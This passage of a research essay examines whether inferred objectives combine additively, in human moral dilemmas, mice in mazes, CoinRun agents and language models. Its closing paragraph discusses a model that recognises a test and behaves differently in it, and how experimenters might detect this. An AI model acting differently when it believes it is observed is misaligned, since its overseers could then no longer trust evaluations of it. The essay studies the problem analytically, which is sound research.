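People who faced the same dilemma often disagreed, which left little room for improvement. Always predicting the majority's choice would be right 80.4% of the time, and even this target is too high, because the majorities were calculated from the same decisions they are used to predict.

How much of the gain came from interactions depends on what counts as a component. A contrast such as "humans against animals" is a single term in the final sum, but its value depends on everyone in both groups. Agrawal and colleagues describe these contrasts as at least as complex as interactions among 20 of the original variables. Interactions account for the whole rise from 75.6% to 76.8% if only the characters are components, but for just the last 0.4 percentage points if the contrasts count too.

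A small average gain can hide large errors in particular cases. In one dilemma, the model with the two penalties predicted that 70% of the 2,541 respondents would sacrifice a human to save an animal, but only 30% did. The human was crossing illegally and the car had to swerve to save them, so both penalties applied, and together they outweighed the difference between the human's weight and the animal's. Giving every human a higher weight would have corrected this prediction but exaggerated how strongly people prefer to save the larger of two groups.

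Agrawal and colleagues then ran three new experiments, with their predictions registered in advance. One tested additivity directly. Participants chose between a child and an old person, or between the same two with an adult added to each side. If people add up the values of those on each side, the two adults cancel and the choice should not change. The researchers predicted that it would change only if the child's side was crossing illegally, because people would excuse a child on its own but not a child with an adult. Three of the four differences they predicted were statistically significant, and they found no significant difference in seven of the eight cases where they predicted none. If people cared less about each additional person, the extra adults could also have changed the choice, but they should have done so whether or not anyone was crossing illegally.

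In another experiment, participants chose whether to save a dog or a human, and they saved criminals between 11% and 28% less often than they saved other people. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that people deny criminals the special protection they give to humans over animals. But the experiment doesn't establish an interaction, because an ordinary sum with a low weight on criminals predicts the same result. The evidence for an interaction comes from the original data, where the model needed a separate term for choices between criminals and animals in addition to the weight on criminals.

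The last experiment concerned crossings with no signal, where it is unclear whether a pedestrian is breaking the law. When the car was heading for a woman or an athlete, participants treated the missing signal as halfway between legal and illegal. When it was heading for a man or a large person, they treated the missing signal almost as if the pedestrian was crossing illegally. Some of this difference may come from measuring "halfway" in percentages. Suppose a missing signal counts as halfway in log-odds. If people save someone 90% of the time when the crossing is legal and 50% when it is illegal, the halfway point in log-odds is 75%, above the average of 70%. If the rates are 50% and 10%, it is 25%, below the average of 30%. A simple sum with logit choice would therefore put the rate for a missing signal below the average for people whom participants seldom save.

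Pooling the decisions of many people can also create an interaction that no individual has. Suppose half of all participants care only about whether a pedestrian is crossing legally, and the other half only about whether the pedestrian is young. Each attribute adds 4 to the log-odds that a participant who cares about it will save the pedestrian. Either attribute alone then raises the pooled rate of saving the pedestrian from 50% to 74%, an increase of about 1.05 in log-odds. Both together raise it to 98%, an increase of 4, whereas the separate effects sum to only about 2.1.

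### What a value means and how much it counts

An observer may disagree with an agent about what a value such as sustainability requires or how important it is. *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) addresses these questions in two stages, assuming that someone has already listed the relevant values.

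1. **Value grounding.** Experts compare pairs of trajectories on one value at a time, for example by saying which of two car journeys is more sustainable. A neural network learns a reward for each value that agrees with these comparisons.
2. **Value system identification.** The observer keeps those rewards fixed, watches which trajectories an agent chooses, and infers how much weight the agent gives to each value.

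Their example is a driver who cares twice as much about efficiency as about sustainability. In the table, the ring road is an addition to their example, and numbers closer to zero are better:

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Weighted sum | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 | −2.0 |
| Motorway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 | −2.1 |
| Ring road | −1.95 | −1.7 | −5.6 | −1.95 |

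Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use the example of a driver who takes the motorway because it is much more sustainable than the city centre, although it is less efficient. They use it to show that a value can be more important without having strict priority. They also warn that the weights depend on the units. If a change of units doubled the sustainability scores, the driver's weight on sustainability would have to halve.

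Their second stage assumes that agents use a weighted sum with no negative weights. This excludes a driver who judges each route by the worse of its two scores. He takes the ring road, which, like the courier's middle route earlier, is never the best choice under such a sum. The assumption also excludes agents who want less of some value, and agents with strict priorities unless a large weight happens to give the same choices.

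The first stage assumes that everyone involved understands the values in roughly the same way. If a driver judges sustainability by noise and the experts judge it by fuel, the observer may conclude that the driver cares little about sustainability when he actually cares a lot.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on simulated firefighters and simulated drivers in a road network inspired by Shanghai's. The meanings of the values were especially hard to learn in the firefighting task. In the driving task, correlations between the values made the weights harder to learn. Neither test can show whether people combine their values linearly, and the researchers leave tests in real situations to future work.

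### Motivation in animals

Biologists studied how motives combine long before inverse reinforcement learning existed. In 1955, Gerard Baerends and colleagues measured courtship in male guppies, whose markings show how ready they are to mate. A small female could prompt the same display from a highly motivated male as a larger female did from a less motivated one. David McFarland and Richard Sibly later called a line joining such equivalent combinations a "motivational isocline". In 1976, Alasdair Houston and McFarland applied conjoint measurement to motivational variables.

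A curved isocline is not evidence that guppies multiply readiness by size, because logarithmic scales would straighten it, just as taking logarithms turns the multiplying courier's product into a sum. Readiness and size are also two causes of a single tendency, so even if we knew how guppies combine them, we would not know how an animal combines separate goals such as feeding and staying safe.

### Thirsty mice in a maze

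More recent work on animals infers whole reward functions from movement. Much of it uses a 2021 experiment by Rosenberg and colleagues, in which 20 mice moved freely for seven hours in a dark maze with 127 nodes. Ten were short of water and could drink at a port deep in the maze, at most once every 90 seconds. The other ten were not short of water and had no port.

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, describe a mouse's reward at time t as a weighted sum of "goal maps", each of which gives every place in the maze a fixed reward:

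r_t(s) = α₁(t) × u₁(s) + α₂(t) × u₂(s) + …

The method infers both the maps u and the weights α, assuming that the weights change gradually. From 200 similar journeys by the thirsty mice, it found one map with a high reward at the port and another with a high reward at the entrance, or "home". The port was more rewarding at first, but home became more rewarding after about six seconds. For the other mice, the method found a home map and an "explore" map, which rewarded many places in the maze but not home. It predicted journeys not used to fit it much better than two methods that assumed a fixed reward.

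This comparison shows that something changes during a journey, but the cause could be a variable missing from the state rather than a change of goals. A mouse that has just drunk has to wait 90 seconds before it can drink again. If the state included the time since the last drink, an ordinary reward for drinking and a smaller one for being at home could send the mouse to the port and then back. Diminishing returns could also explain the change. If the value of water is the square root of the total amount drunk, the first unit adds 1 and the fourth adds 0.27, so the weight on water would appear to fall even though the mouse's objective stayed the same.

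The "water" and "home" maps are easy to interpret, but other maps fit the data equally well. Ashwood and colleagues point out that doubling a map and halving its weight leaves the total reward unchanged. Mixing the maps can also leave it unchanged if the weights are adjusted to match. Suppose the port is worth 3 and home is worth 1. This could come from a water map with a weight of 3 and a home map with a weight of 1. It could also come from a map that gives 1 to both places, with a weight of 2, and a map that gives 1 to the port and −1 to home, with a weight of 1. The method penalises large rewards in the maps and rapid changes in the weights, but neither penalty rules out such mixtures, because rotating the maps and weights together leaves both penalties the same.

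Comparing the two groups of mice resembles a devaluation experiment, since only one group was thirsty. But only the thirsty mice had a port in their maze, so the comparison cannot show whether thirst itself suppresses exploration. An experimenter would also need to test thirsty mice in a maze without a port, and mice that are not thirsty in a maze with one.

### Taking turns or wanting both?

Other models of the same mice assume that only one reward is active at a time and that a mouse switches abruptly from one to another. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) labels the two intentions of the thirsty mice "thirsty" and "tired", and concludes that abrupt switches describe changes of intention better than gradual ones.

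In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) let a mouse's chance of switching modes depend on its location, and its reward depend on where it had just been. They divided the movements of thirsty mice into 238 sequences of 500 steps, many times longer than the journeys in earlier studies. Models with both kinds of dependence predicted unseen sequences best. Three modes fitted better than two, four or five, and the researchers called them "water", "home" and "explore".

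However, the modes are not single goals. In the explore mode, the reward on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.7 for reaching the port from elsewhere, 0.4 for staying there and 1.0 for leaving. An exploring mouse therefore still seems to value water. Its reward could combine several goals in any way, so goals could interact within a mode even though the mouse switches between modes.

Ke and colleagues also inferred rewards for a different group of mice, which wandered around an empty arena, and compared them with dopamine recorded in the mice's brains by the researchers who collected the data. The correlations were 0.40 and 0.48 in two of five modes and between 0.04 and 0.27 in the other three, which is modest support for some of the inferred rewards.

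A newer switching model, *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026), learns how much of the past matters. On the maze data, its log-likelihood on unseen sequences was −0.65, against −0.73 for the model of Ke and colleagues. If these are natural logarithms per move, the newer model gave the mice's actual moves about 8% more probability on average. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) reports that its reward maps for the maze closely match those of an earlier study. But it started from that study's division of the data into tasks, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

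None of this settles whether mice pursue one goal at a time or several at once. The model of Ashwood and colleagues uses the same weights for every journey at a given second. If each mouse switches abruptly from water to home, but at a different moment, the shared weights will change gradually. A switching model can then fit better just because it allows each journey its own timing. A fairer comparison would use a weighted sum whose weights can change separately in each journey. In their main comparisons, Ke and colleagues test their model against a single fixed reward, other switching models and models of movement without rewards, but not against a weighted sum of this kind.

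Suppose that six seconds into a journey, half of all moves are towards the port and half towards home. Half the mice might want only water and the rest only to go home, or every mouse might want both equally. The next few moves may not be enough to tell these cases apart. A mouse with only one goal should keep going in the same direction, but a mouse with both goals may also keep going, since the port becomes more attractive as it gets closer.

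The maze makes the question harder because water and home are in different places, so a mouse can't choose a compromise. An experimenter could add one. Suppose one place scores 10 for water and 0 for safety, and another scores 0 for water and 10 for safety. The table shows whether a mouse would choose a third place over both of them:

| How the mouse combines its goals | Third place scores (6,6) | Third place scores (4,4) |
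|---|---|---|
| One goal at a time | no (6 against 10) | no (4 against 10) |
| Sum with equal weights | yes (6 against 5) | no (4 against 5) |
| Minimum | yes (6 against 0) | yes (4 against 0) |

The experimenter would first have to put water and safety on comparable scales. They would also have to test the adding mouse while its weight on each goal is between 40% and 60%, because it prefers (6,6) only in that range.

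### How often did anyone test for interaction?

The main studies differ in what they assumed and what they checked:

| Study | Demonstrators | Combination rule | Test for interaction between goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rothkopf and Ballard | Simulated walker | Sum | None |
| Zhang and colleagues | 25 people | Sum | Indirect, and found none |
| Agrawal and colleagues | Website visitors, 15.2 million decisions | Sum, with interactions added | Direct, and found some |
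| Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues | Simulated agents | Weighted sum | None |
| Ashwood and colleagues | 20 mice | Weighted sum with changing weights | None |
| Ke and colleagues | 10 mice in a maze, others in an arena | One reward at a time | None |

Only Agrawal and colleagues directly compared a sum with a model that included interactions, and they found that the interactions improved the predictions. One study can't show how often additivity fails, particularly when the researchers deliberately searched for the cases where a sum did worst. The liver study described earlier compared a sum with a priority order but did not report which predicted the real decisions better.

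A small study may also find that a sum fits people's choices only because it has too little data to detect an interaction. Suppose an interaction changes a choice rate by two percentage points. With rates near 50%, a two-by-two experiment would need about 10,000 choices in each of its four conditions for that effect to be twice its standard error. Zhang and colleagues had about 10,000 steps per instruction from all 25 students together, and most of those steps would not have involved a target and an obstacle at the same time. Agrawal and colleagues had 15 million decisions, so they could detect much smaller effects.

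## Can the objectives of a trained AI system be separated from its behaviour?

An AI system is a more convenient demonstrator than a person or a mouse. An experimenter can copy it and start every copy from the same state, which makes it easy to collect the 10,000 choices per condition needed to detect a small interaction. The developers may also know what reward they used in training, so an observer can compare the inferred reward with that one. But the system may still pursue something other than the reward it was trained on.

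### Goals that training never separated

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, so getting the coin and going right earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin to a random place, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

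An agent that only runs right will sometimes hit the coin by accident. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got a randomly placed coin in 59.1% of levels, against 55.5% for a baseline agent, but it may only have been better at dodging hazards. Another replication, in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), found that agents trained with the coin placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level later found it wherever it was placed.

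The agent's original behaviour fitted the goal "go right", but the agent might instead have been heading for the wall at the end. Langosco and colleagues therefore made the wall permeable. The agent went through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there. Yet the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, so an observer who inferred the goal from the critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

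Amin and Singh called ambiguity about an agent's goal experimental if a new environment can remove it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) deals with this kind of ambiguity and calls levels that cannot separate the possible goals "non-distinguishing". In two of its maze tasks, agents trained with each method scored well on such levels, so a high score there did not show which goal an agent had learned.

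Another of the 2021 experiments made an agent choose between the colour and the shape of its goal. The agent had been trained to reach a yellow line, and it chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Colour mattered more than shape in that choice, but one pair of objects is not enough to determine how the two combine.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested many more combinations. They trained 298 agents to reach objects with a particular colour and shape, often with a second stage of training on a different object. They then offered each agent all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects. For the 108 agents trained without distracting objects, a logit model with one score per object correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 90% of the pairs not used to fit it. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite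 of the result with the gem.

Brown and Young assume that an object's value is the sum of a value for its colour and a value for its shape, and that training raises both until their sum reaches a certain level. Suppose that level is 4 and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on a red cross gives 2 to red and 2 to crosses. A black cross is then already worth 2, so training on it next adds only 1 to black and 1 to crosses. The agent then prefers a red ring to a black one, and the opposite order of training would reverse this preference. The real agents showed order effects of this kind, although a model that ignored the order predicted their choices almost as well.

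Brown and Young could have detected an interaction here. They also tried a model with an extra term for each pair of features, which could represent a special attraction to red crosses. It predicted less accurately than the additive model. However, to limit the number of parameters, they had removed the part of this model that let training on one feature change the value of another, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of interactions.

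### Reconstructing the reward of a language model

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare responses, a program called a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) used a toxicity classifier as the reward for two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They then searched for a weighted sum of the models' internal features that scored non-toxic text above toxic text. The inferred rewards classified 84% and 89% of test sentences correctly. Retraining the smaller model with its inferred reward cut the share of toxic outputs from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% for the original reward. But many different rewards worked about equally well, some mainly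 penalising toxic text and others mainly rewarding harmless text.

The search relied on knowing the goal in advance, because it compared text known to be toxic with text known not to be. It also covered only one goal, so it could not have revealed an interaction between goals.

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) inferred a probability distribution over weighted sums rather than a single weighted sum. They updated it using pairs of responses to the same prompt, one from before the model was trained and one from after. They tested models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters and divided the data into five rounds. When they trained a new model on the average reward from the first round, it produced repetitive, broken-off text that merely avoided toxic words. Training on rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as well as training on the true reward.

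The distribution narrowed from round to round, which Bou and colleagues take as evidence that the ambiguity was shrinking. But it covers only weighted sums, so it could narrow around the wrong answer if the true reward is not a weighted sum. The narrowing may also be modest. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the log determinant of the covariance matrix, a measure of the distribution's volume, was −196 with a single round and −897 with successive rounds. If the features are the 2,048 numbers in that model's hidden state, the typical weight's standard deviation was only about 16% smaller with successive rounds than with a single round. Bou and colleagues tested their method on helpfulness and toxicity separately, so they could not have detected an interaction between the two.

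In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) represented the reward with a neural network, so the reward can take any form. They trained language models on five known reward models and tried to reconstruct each reward from the language models' responses before and after training. The reconstructed rewards had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with the true rewards. Models trained on the reconstructed rewards won 46% to 49% of head-to-head comparisons against the original models, where 50% would mean the two were equally good.

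Beigi and colleagues split each reconstructed reward into a sum of readable features, such as padding or needless caveats. Any reward from their network can be split this way because its last layer is linear, so the split is not evidence that the goals combine additively. One feature could also represent "polite and wrong", which would hide an interaction inside a single term. The correlation was lowest for ArmoRM-8B, a reward model built from several objectives. They could have used this model to check whether the method recovers separate components, but they compared only the totals. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) looks for components more directly, by using a language model to read how responses change during training and list distinct objectives, but the list does not show how those objectives combine.

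An observer with access to a model from before and after training could test the rule. Training usually includes a penalty of strength β for moving away from the earlier model. If the training fully succeeds, the reward for a response y is

R(y) = β ln [P_after(y) / P_before(y)] + a constant for each prompt.

Logit choice then follows from the training objective and needs no assumption about psychology. Suppose there are four possible responses, the earlier model gives each a probability of 25%, and β is 1. The table shows the probabilities after training with two different rewards:

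| Response | One point for accuracy, one for kindness | Two points, but only for both together |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate and blunt | 7% | 10% |
| Accurate and blunt | 20% | 10% |
| Inaccurate and kind | 20% | 10% |
| Accurate and kind | 53% | 71% |

The observer can calculate the interaction contrast from the four log ratios, because the constant cancels. The contrast is 0 for the first reward and 2 for the second. None of the three reconstruction studies made this comparison. The comparison would require people to judge accuracy and kindness separately, and it would show only what training had changed, not goals the model already had.

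### Utilities fitted to forced choices

Another approach is to ask a model which of two outcomes it prefers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this with 500 outcomes and 23 language models. They gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and assumed that

P(x preferred to y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This resembles logit choice, except that some outcomes can be noisier than others. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a circle of preferences. The utility of a gamble was also close to the average utility of its outcomes, and closer in more capable models.

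"Utility Engineering" compares goods by fitting the utility of N units of each with the curve a·ln N + b. It reports that GPT-4o valued one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States. The experiments varied one good at a time, so they could not have revealed an interaction between goods. For example, suppose one model values saving x lives in one country and y in another at ln(1 + x) + ln(1 + y), and a second values them at ln(1 + x + y). The formulas agree when only one country is involved. But the first model is indifferent between saving 9 people in each country and saving 99 in one, while the second, under logit choice with σ = 1, chooses to save the 99 about 84% of the time. To distinguish the models, an experimenter would need to offer options that save people in both countries.

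### Honesty against kindness

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, started from a theory of how people combine goals. In their task, a speaker gives somebody's cake between one and five stars in private, and a language model chooses what the speaker would say from eight phrases, such as "not amazing". The theory gives each phrase a value of

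w₁ × informativeness + w₂ × kindness + w₃ × self-presentation,

and assumes logit choice. Self-presentation is how well the phrase conveys the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to be seen to have.

They tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with different amounts of reasoning. On a scale from 0 (kindness only) to 1 (information only), the balance that the models projected moved about 0.23 towards information when they were allowed a little reasoning. Instructions to be informative or kind shifted the models' weights in the expected directions, and by more than the same instructions had shifted people's.

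The fitted weights predicted new responses with a mean squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for random weights. This shows that the weights matter, but it doesn't show that the goals combine additively, because Murthy and colleagues did not fit a rule in which the goals interact. They might have been able to detect an interaction, since the phrases vary in both honesty and kindness. Even then, whether the goals add would depend on the scale used to measure them. Informativeness is the logarithm of a probability, so the same model could be described as multiplying its goals.

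*Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) studied value conflicts inside five models. It represents a conflict between two values as the difference between their "loadings", which it reads from the model's internal activity. If this representation is right, loadings learned from some pairs of values should predict conflicts between new pairs. They did so fairly well for conflicts involving helpfulness or autonomy, but failed for some other values. An interaction between values could cause such failures, but so could poor measurements.

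*Do large language models rank moral values?* (November 2026) tests whether a model's judgements about seven moral principles fit a single ranking. To pass, the model must judge a violation of the higher-ranked principle in every pair to be worse with at least a minimum probability. Passing would not establish strict priority, because the model could still judge several violations of a lower principle to be worse than one violation of a higher one.

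### Factorial tests of current models

*Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (2026) combines two system objectives with four kinds of manipulative wording, and measures factual accuracy and deference to the user. It estimates how much the effect of each kind of wording depends on the objective. The estimates are in log-odds, which avoids some of the spurious interactions that percentages create. But the experiment treats accuracy and deference as outcomes, so it does not show how a model combines them as goals.

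*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) comes closer. It had twenty models from ten providers choose between tasks and then perform the ones they chose. The models picked the short version over the long one more often when a task was tedious than when it was creative. This is like comparing how often the courier takes the safer trip at two different speeds, and it suggests that length and tedium interact. The evidence would be stronger if the extra length added the same amount of work to both kinds of task.

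### Do the choices reflect an objective?

One objection is that a model's stated choices may not match its actions. Mazeika and colleagues relied mainly on stated preferences, though they also found that the largest models gave their highest-utility answer to more than 60% of open-ended questions. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven recent models and predicted 94% of held-out choices, but reported that the preferences failed to act as incentives in the models' behaviour. *AI Revealed Preferences* required models to carry out the tasks they chose, which answers the objection for those tasks. *Mind the Gap* (2026) explains that the size of the gap between statements and choices also depends on how the models are asked, so a gap found in one study is not a fixed property of the model.

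Small changes in presentation can also have large effects on behaviour. *SameFact* (2026) gave six models the same safety facts through different interfaces. The facts changed the first action of one model, GLM, by 36.1 percentage points with one interface and by 0.1 with another. An observer who used only the second interface would conclude that the model ignored safety. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model's ranking of countries changes with the context of its deployment.

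Researchers usually deal with a model's sensitivity to wording and option order by rewording each question, swapping the options and averaging the answers. This removes a bias towards the first option, but it also makes a model that always picks the first option look indifferent between the options. Averaging over contexts can also create an interaction that isn't present in any single context, just as pooling answers from different people can. Treating wording and option order as factors in the experiment avoids both problems, and is practical because models can answer enough questions.

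A deeper objection is that a model may have no stable objective. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that several rankings predict models' choices better than one, even after varying the wording and presenting the options in both orders. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) used several kinds of question to ask models to estimate a described person's preferences for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. It then tested whether any utility measured in dollars could reproduce the average answers. The test lets the features of a flight combine in any way, so a failure counts against sums, products and minimums. But the test concerns estimates of someone else's preferences, so the model's own could still be consistent.

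The high accuracy of fitted utilities is a partial reply, since random choices would not be predictable. It is weaker evidence than it seems, because most pairs of outcomes may be easy to rank. If 90% of comparisons were obvious and the utilities did no better than chance on the rest, they would still predict 95% of choices correctly. Interactions matter most in close comparisons, where the fit is least certain. Several rankings may also come from one objective that depends on the context. An experimenter can test this by checking whether the same context always produces the same ranking. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) proposes a related test of whether the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same when a third is added.

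Finally, a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Asking more test questions would not reveal this, because an objective that applies everywhere and one that applies only in tests would produce the same answers. Experimenters can hide the choice in an ordinary task, or vary the signs of a test independently of everything else and see whether the model's choices change. Neither method works if the model notices signs of a test that the experimenters do not know about. Examining the model's internal activity may help, and Mazeika and colleagues could predict models' utilities from it. But they trained their predictor on the models' answers to test questions, so it would learn false preferences if the test had changed those answers.
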